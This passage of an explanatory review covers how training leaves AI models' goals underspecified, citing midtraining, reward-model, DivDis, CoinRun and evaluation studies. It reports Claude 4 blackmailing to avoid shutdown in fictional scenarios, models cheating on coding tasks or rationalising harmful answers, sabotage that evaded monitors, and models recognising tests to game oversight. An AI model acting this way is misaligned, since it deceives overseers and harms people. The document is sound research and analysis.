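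Baines and colleagues also questioned the two charter-trained models, which had followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time. They quizzed the models on the rules and asked how they would choose a crew, or what they would do in a different setting, such as when a fairness policy favours one supplier but another is cheaper. The two models gave nearly the same results throughout. A developer who relied on such questions would not have known that one of the models usually broke the charter.

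Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between documents and behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma 4 26B on ambiguous voyages, rewarding correct assignments instead of showing it examples to copy. When the model answered without written reasoning, midtraining on the charter raised the rate at which it followed the charter by only 8 points, less than after ordinary fine-tuning, and it usually chose profit. When it reasoned first, the documents had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it could no longer recall some of the rules or could recall them but did not apply them.

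Most of these results come from one training run per condition, so small differences may be due to the random seed. The collapse after 164 profit examples is unlikely to be due to the seed, because it also occurred in two smaller models, where charter-following fell from 75% to 5% and from 65% to 9%. It is less clear how far the result applies outside this simple invented task. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones they used.

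### Rules without examples

A developer can rarely demonstrate every kind of good behaviour, so midtraining would be valuable if it could teach a model some rules from descriptions alone. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. All seven appeared in the documents, but only five ever determined the answer in the fine-tuning examples. This time the motives conflicted in every example, and the answer always followed the charter.

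The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the charter's choice 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped even less when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules and left only descriptions.

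In a second experiment, fine-tuning made models worse at following rules it did not demonstrate. The researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", with unusual rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. The midtraining documents covered eight rules that the researchers later tested, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of them.

| Model | Rules | Before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples |
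|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Not demonstrated | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Not demonstrated | 48% | 9% |

The percentages show how often the models used each set of rules on problems that called for them. Baines and colleagues found the decline surprising. One possible explanation is that the models learned which features a Python 4 program normally contains from examples that did not include the undemonstrated ones. A developer who tested only the demonstrated rules would have seen steady improvement.

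### A more hopeful result

Li and colleagues (2026) reported that midtraining a model on a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, improves what it learns from later fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues repeated parts of that study as closely as the published materials allowed.

In one part, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordable products or to America. Fine-tuning then taught the model to favour cream cheese. If the documents determine how that preference generalises, the model should come to favour affordable things in general in the first case and American things in the second.

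Documents about America might make a model more pro-American even without fine-tuning, so Baines and colleagues calculated how much the two stages achieve together beyond their separate effects. If T measures the wider preference, the quantity is

[T(documents and fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)].

A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning. Across six models and two preferences, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to count as positive. The effects were also inconsistent between the two preferences. Llama had the largest effect for America (0.160) but none for affordability. The largest effect for affordability was in Mistral Nemo (0.199), which had none for America.

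A second replication, which measured how often Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in simulated work, supports Li and colleagues more strongly. When all the fine-tuning examples followed the specification, the rate was 6% with midtraining and 44% without it. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, the rates were 31% and 65%. Midtraining therefore gave substantial protection, although a few bad examples made the midtrained model several times more likely to take harmful actions. When 20% of the examples were bad, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, did not return to its starting rate until 80% were bad.

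### Does a taught motive last?

After they learn from documents, commercial models undergo extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined what happens to the effects of midtraining during that stage. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, trained a second on as many documents about systems that behave badly, and gave a third neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

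On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On tests of conversation, the first two usually got similar scores, at least as good as the third's. On tests where the model used tools, the averages did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made questions of good conduct more prominent to the model.

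Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, set up a conflict between a taught character and a later reward. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a "constitution" of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

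After 60 steps of this training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%. The rate for the models trained on the constitution was 60%. After 120 steps the rates were about equal. Rewarding answers that followed the constitution on other questions at the same time slowed the change, but the harmful rate still reached 65%. The models often generated arguments that their rules did not apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". Such arguments preceded 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers and 34% of the original model's.

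This experiment tests how well a motive holds up under a reward that contradicts it, which is harder than guiding behavior the reward leaves open. When Khursheed and colleagues instead rewarded cheating in coding environments, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat there but still cheated less than the original model on different, written tasks.

Training can also improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains, and that these gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Their method rewards the intended behaviour directly, while OpenAI's midtraining study used documents to influence behaviour that later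 training never addressed.

### A model built to fail elsewhere

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which training on one kind of task makes performance on another collapse. Both tasks used the same multiple-choice science questions, with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Afterwards, the model began its answers as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the label.

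The researchers next used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, since the questions were the same. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

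An idealised calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies πᵢ with weights wᵢ that add up to 1:

π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + ….

If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ in training and the whole mixture earns r̄, each step of training changes the score that sets the policy's weight in proportion to

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of 0.5. The mixture earns 0.3, so Alice's score rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls by the same amount. Questions labelled B do not enter the calculation, so nothing prevents the model from getting worse at them.

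Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial weight increases its lead. Suppose two policies each receive a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while a third receives nothing and has the remaining 0.4. The mixture's average reward is 0.6, and the first policy's score rises twice as fast as the second's (0.16 versus 0.08). In this idealised setting, reinforcement learning strengthens an existing preference between two policies even though their rewards are equal.

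A larger version of the experiment used six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. After training on labels A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of questions with those labels correctly and refused every question with the other three. Training on three kinds of task did no more than training on one to prevent refusals on the kinds left out, because the model already contained a policy that matched the training set exactly.

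These models are highly artificial. The researchers taught them the faulty policies on purpose, marked each kind of task with a label and had each character announce its name. The labels stand in for the cues that a real model might use to tell training tasks from real ones. The researchers made some of the artificial features more natural one at a time, and the result held, for example, when the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science questions, and when the model had 27 billion parameters. They found it hard to make all the features natural together. The experiments therefore show that training can shift failures to untrained tasks, but not how often it does.

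### Safety training that covered only conversation

Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios that gave it control of tools such as email. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had not taught the model how to behave when it could act on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

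Several results support this explanation. Harmful behaviour did not increase during later reinforcement learning, although it should have if that training had rewarded it. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude. Similarly, a model in a separate Anthropic experiment learned to cheat on coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

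Adding variety to the safety training helped, even when the variety had little to do with the failure. The researchers added tool descriptions to the training conversations and varied the opening instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but harmful behaviour with tools still fell substantially.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test. Its average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15% across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

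A different dataset matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These examples are much less like the test because the model never has to act. Training on them still improved behaviour in a broader automated assessment, whereas training on dilemmas close to the test had lowered the test score without improving behaviour in other assessments.

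The released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Midtraining-style documents also worked better here than in OpenAI's study. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories of AI systems behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and similar improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents came from another research group and described fictional AI systems facing specific choices, while Anthropic's explained the character of the model being trained. Kutasov and colleagues believe that good behaviour generalises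 because the model is taught the reasons for it. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons, but the reasons they tested were unusual, since one constitution derived even the rule against harm from American interests.

### Graders that make the same mistake

The reward models used to train language models can also be underspecified. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined reward models that agree on familiar answers but diverge once a language model is trained to raise their scores. That training produces unfamiliar answers, some of which score well because of a reward model's mistakes.

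Averaging several reward models reduces the problem, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one may not score well on the others. But *Helping or Herding?* also describes several exploits that averaging did not prevent.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why. Averaging n reward models shrinks the harm from their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n, but any error they share remains. Suppose each model's score for an answer has a random error of 1 point and all of them overrate long answers by half a point. With 100 models, the random error of the average is 0.1, but long answers still get an extra half point. A model trained to maximize the average score will learn to write long answers.

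*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. Several language models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same happened with a single judge.

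## What can narrow the choice besides more diverse training?

Developers can also test several trained models and keep the best, label a few cases on which candidate models disagree, let the system ask a person for help, or examine the system's internal workings. Each approach adds information that the training data lacked, and each fails if that information doesn't distinguish the intended solution from other solutions that fit the training data. Behavioural tests are also less reliable for recent language models, which can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

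### Retraining and selecting

D'Amour and colleagues advise developers to test for every required behaviour that the held-out test does not guarantee. They express these requirements as contracts, which are statements about a predictor's behaviour that a stress test can prove false. A contract for the bird classifier might be that changing the background never changes the label. The developer could train several copies, test them all on pictures of birds in streets, and keep one that passes.

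The new information comes from the test pictures, so they must include a case on which the solutions differ. A developer who has never thought of the background as a problem is unlikely to include such a case.

The pipeline must also produce a sound copy in the first place. If a share q of copies is sound, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten copies, the chance that at least one is sound is 89% if one copy in five is sound on average, but only about 10% if one in a hundred is. In CoinRun, agents ran past the coin with every seed, so retraining alone would not have given the developer a sound agent to select.

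Selection requires more copies when there are several requirements. Suppose that half of all copies meet each requirement, and that meeting one doesn't make a copy more or less likely to meet another. Then only one copy in 16 will meet four requirements, and one in 32 will meet five. A developer who selects on the first requirement alone leaves the others to chance. The language results from the 2020 study suggest this is a realistic worry, because copies that did well on one stress test often did no better on others.

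D'Amour and colleagues also want training methods that directly push a pipeline towards the right solution. Their results suggest that this need not reduce held-out accuracy. For example, the kidney-injury model did no worse on held-out records when the researchers removed the time of day.

### Predictors trained to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains predictors to differ and then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. Retraining, by contrast, relies on chance to produce different predictors. DivDis needs unlabelled examples from the setting where the predictor will be used, as well as the labelled training data.

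DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training minimises

Σ error(i) + λ₁·Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂·Σ R(i),

where i and j are heads and the λs are weights that the developer sets. The first term is each head's error on the labelled data, so every head has to fit them. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. For labels a and b, it is

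MI = Σ p(a, b)·ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].

In the study's running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show each animal on each background equally often, and the first head classifies by the animal. The table gives the mutual information for three possible second heads.

| Second head | Agrees with the first | Mutual information |
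|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | Always | 0.69 |
| Goes by the background | Half the time | 0 |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's answer | Never | 0.69 |

The head that uses a different feature has the lowest mutual information. Penalising agreement alone would instead favour the head that always contradicts the first, even though that head also relies on the animal. A head that labelled every unlabelled picture a cow would also have a mutual information of zero. The third term, R, discourages this by penalising a head whose overall mix of labels differs greatly from what the developer expects.

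In the second stage, the program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and a person labels a few of them. For a cow on sand, one head predicts "cow" and the other "camel", so a single correct label is enough to choose between them. Labelling a cow on grass would not help, because both heads predict "cow".

The method can go wrong if every unlabelled picture reverses the training pattern, with all the cows on sand and all the camels on grass. The animal head and the background head then always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is 0.69, the maximum. The penalty would push training away from the pair of heads that the developer needs. The unlabelled pictures therefore have to mix the features in new ways, not just reverse the old pattern.

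### What a few labels can do

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. In their training set, the background always matched the type of bird. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method, with two heads or models | Worst-group accuracy |
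|---|---|
| Two independently trained models | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better model | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary models gained only about one point, because neither had learned a good alternative to the background. This is direct evidence against relying on new seeds when the inductive bias strongly favours the wrong feature.

The extra labels also helped more when used to choose a head than when used for further training. With four labelled images from the new setting, DivDis outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

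Another experiment paired a very simple feature with a harder one. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and the intended feature was the vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. On new combinations, the existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got more than 75% right and needed only one label to find the better head.

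DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, where the test slides come from a hospital not seen in training, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides. The researchers had not built a perfect misleading pattern into this training data, so the result is better evidence that the method can help with ordinary variation.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. When the developer could use group labels to tune each method's settings, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best rival. Without group labels, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and the best rival fell to 40.6%. DivDis is therefore most useful to a developer who does not know in advance which groups a model will handle badly.

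### Differences that matter on real pictures

Teney and colleagues also train deliberately different models, but they compare how the models react to small changes in the input. A model's gradient at a picture lists how much its score would change with each input number. For two models f₁ and f₂, the penalty is

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

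Suppose x₁ measures how bird-like the object is and x₂ measures how green the background is. The models f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂ have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is 0. If the second model were x₁ + x₂, the penalty would be 1/2.

The input could also include a third number, x₃, that is zero in every real photograph. The models x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ have gradients (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are at right angles, so the penalty is again 0. Yet they give the same answer for every real photograph. Images have a huge number of directions like x₃, because most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph.

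Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that would not occur in natural pictures. A program learns how natural pictures vary from a broad collection of unlabelled images. In the example, this penalty pushes the weight on x₃ towards zero, so the models can differ only in how they use x₁ and x₂.

The number of distinct models that satisfy both penalties roughly indicates how ambiguous the task is. One task was to answer questions about pictures, such as whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. Three models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures.

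Teney and colleagues criticise DivDis and a similar method for learning only two models, when real pictures may contain many predictive features and their own test pictures contain four. DivDis can have more heads, and Lee and colleagues used 20 on a simple problem with two input numbers, but most of their experiments used two. If neither of the two heads has learned the intended feature, a person choosing between them has no correct option.

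Neither method can make the final choice from the original data. Teney and colleagues say the developer must provide a basis for choosing, such as labelled examples from the new conditions or an expert's knowledge of which features matter.

### Asking for help

A system could also leave some of the ambiguity unresolved and ask a person whenever it meets an unfamiliar case. This saves the developer from having to predict every such case, but it takes up the person's time. If p is the chance of a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost and c is the cost of asking, it pays to ask when

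p·L > c.

For example, if the penalty is 10 for missing a coin and 0.1 for asking a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of missing the coin is above 1%. That chance is hard to estimate because an agent that has learned the wrong goal may be most confident when making its worst mistakes.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested letting an agent ask for help in CoinRun. They took an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end and ran it in 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. A second agent, trained on levels like these, stood in for the human supervisor and chose the move whenever the first agent asked. The researchers compared methods that asked equally often, rather than subtracting a penalty for each question, because the right penalty varies so much between applications.

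Their first methods made the agent ask when it was unsure of its next move. One triggered a question when the probability of the agent's most likely move was unusually low compared with the training levels. All five versions did better than never asking, even when questions were rare. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it came across the coin, which was the actual difference from training.

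A program that detects unusual inputs worked better when given the agent's internal values than when given the screen, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels.

However, asking at random worked as well as the anomaly detector and clearly better than asking when unsure. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from the supervisor's moves, and little from the agent recognising unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

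To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two helper programs on the test levels themselves, which a real developer usually couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method. The one given the screen image requested help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal values requested help more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). It had learned to request help near ledges, where the supervisor's advice on jumping often led to a coin.

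Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal values do not represent the coin at all, which may be slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues' agents reached a visible coin a little more often than they would have reached an invisible one. The helper did well by asking near ledges, so training put little pressure on it to detect a faint trace of the coin. Even so, if the network barely represents the coin, an alarm that depends on the network's internal values will be unreliable.

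Disagreement among several trained models can also trigger a question, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models independently has a 50% chance of relying on the background. All five will do so only 3% of the time, so a pigeon on a pavement will usually cause some disagreement. If the inductive bias raises the chance to 99%, all five will rely on the background 95% of the time and agree that the pigeon is a car, so no question will be triggered.

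Adding more models helps little in that case. Heads trained to disagree, as in DivDis, could give a better warning, provided the unlabelled examples include something like the pigeon.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can sometimes choose between predictors by examining what they respond to. Lee and colleagues did this with the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle. They took a training picture that both heads labeled the same way and used Grad-CAM, a standard technique, to highlight the regions that most affected each head's prediction. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the label refers to the vehicle could choose the right head from that one picture, without any new data.

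The same approach is harder with an agent's goal, because a goal doesn't correspond to a region of the screen. In 2023, researchers studying the maze-solving network changed where the mouse went by replacing the values in the channels that tracked the cheese. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the network uses the information in those channels.

Finding such a representation is not enough to predict what the mouse will do. The mouse still often walked past the cheese, so a developer who found only those channels might have wrongly concluded that it reliably sought cheese.

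Similarly, the theorem in *General agents contain world models* does not prove that a capable agent plans with the world model encoded in its policy. The proof also covers only fully observable environments.

In 2026, researchers proposed extending this work to a science of language models' motivations. They argue that cataloguing a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour on those prompts. Measuring the model's internal values, or running experiments that put two motives in conflict, might distinguish between them.

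One proposal is to infer the order of priorities a model actually follows from its behaviour, explanations and internal values. A researcher might find that the model puts avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, then vary the size of the harm to find the point where that order reverses. The dispatcher experiments used a similar method, making the charter's crew steadily more expensive.

So far this is mostly a research plan. Its proponents accept that existing accounts of model motives use little evidence from inside the models and predict little about new situations. They also warn that plain words such as "helpful" may be too coarse to describe what a network has learned.

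Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than interpreting its internal values, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra includes incriminating information in its reasoning less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI found these problems mainly in adversarial tests, and overall the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

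### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

A developer who cannot see an agent's internals has to predict its future behaviour from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour and derive bounds on what the agent may do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds set a theoretical limit on how precisely an observer can predict such an agent from behavioural data alone.

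A simple calculation, not taken from the study, shows how data can restrict a prediction without settling it. Suppose an agent wants as many patients as possible to recover and must give everyone either a drug or another treatment. In the records it learned from, doctors gave the drug to half of the patients, and 80% of those who received it recovered. The doctors may have chosen the patients most likely to benefit.

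The treated patients who recovered make up 40% of all patients. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 40% if none of the untreated half recovered and 90% if they all did. The agent's belief about this rate could lie anywhere in that range and still fit the records.

| Recovery rate of the other treatment | What the agent will choose |
|---|---|
| 30% | The drug |
| 60% | Cannot be predicted |
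| 95% | The other treatment |

More records of the same kind would make the 80% figure more precise but would leave the range almost as wide. A trial that assigned the drug at random would narrow the range by showing how the other patients respond. The observer in this example already knows what the agent wants. If the observer is also unsure of the goal, even the choices in the first and last rows may be hard to predict.

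Behavioural evidence is still useful despite this uncertainty. In the example, an observer can confidently predict the agent's choice whenever the other treatment cures fewer than 40% or more than 90% of patients. How much the uncertainty matters in practice depends on whether the important situations fall inside the range where several choices remain possible.

### Tests that a model can recognise

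Stress tests work only if a model behaves similarly in the test and in real use. A model that can tell them apart could behave well in the test and differently in real use, much as a mouse might seek the cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones. The test would then fail to distinguish this model from one that behaves well in both settings, however carefully its designers had chosen the scenario.

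Language models recognise some tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may conceal a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

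Passing tests can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure. If the tests are like real use, this supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises nine in ten of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 are informative, and the same result is compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

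That calculation assumes the model uses its knowledge in the worst possible way. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, so counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning doesn't show how much the score is inflated. OpenAI also warns that such thoughts may not stay visible in written reasoning.

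Evaluators have become more cautious as a result. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A later update to its system card added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The British government's AI Security Institute found that two recent Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

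More realistic tests can help. Some models released in 2025 could barely distinguish carefully built coding tests from records of real use. Newer models may be better at telling them apart, so evaluators would have to check each one again.

Training several copies and keeping the best is also less reliable if models can recognise tests. If some copies pass because they are well behaved and others because they recognise the test, their scores will not distinguish the two groups. Choosing the highest scorer could then favour the copies that are best at recognising tests.
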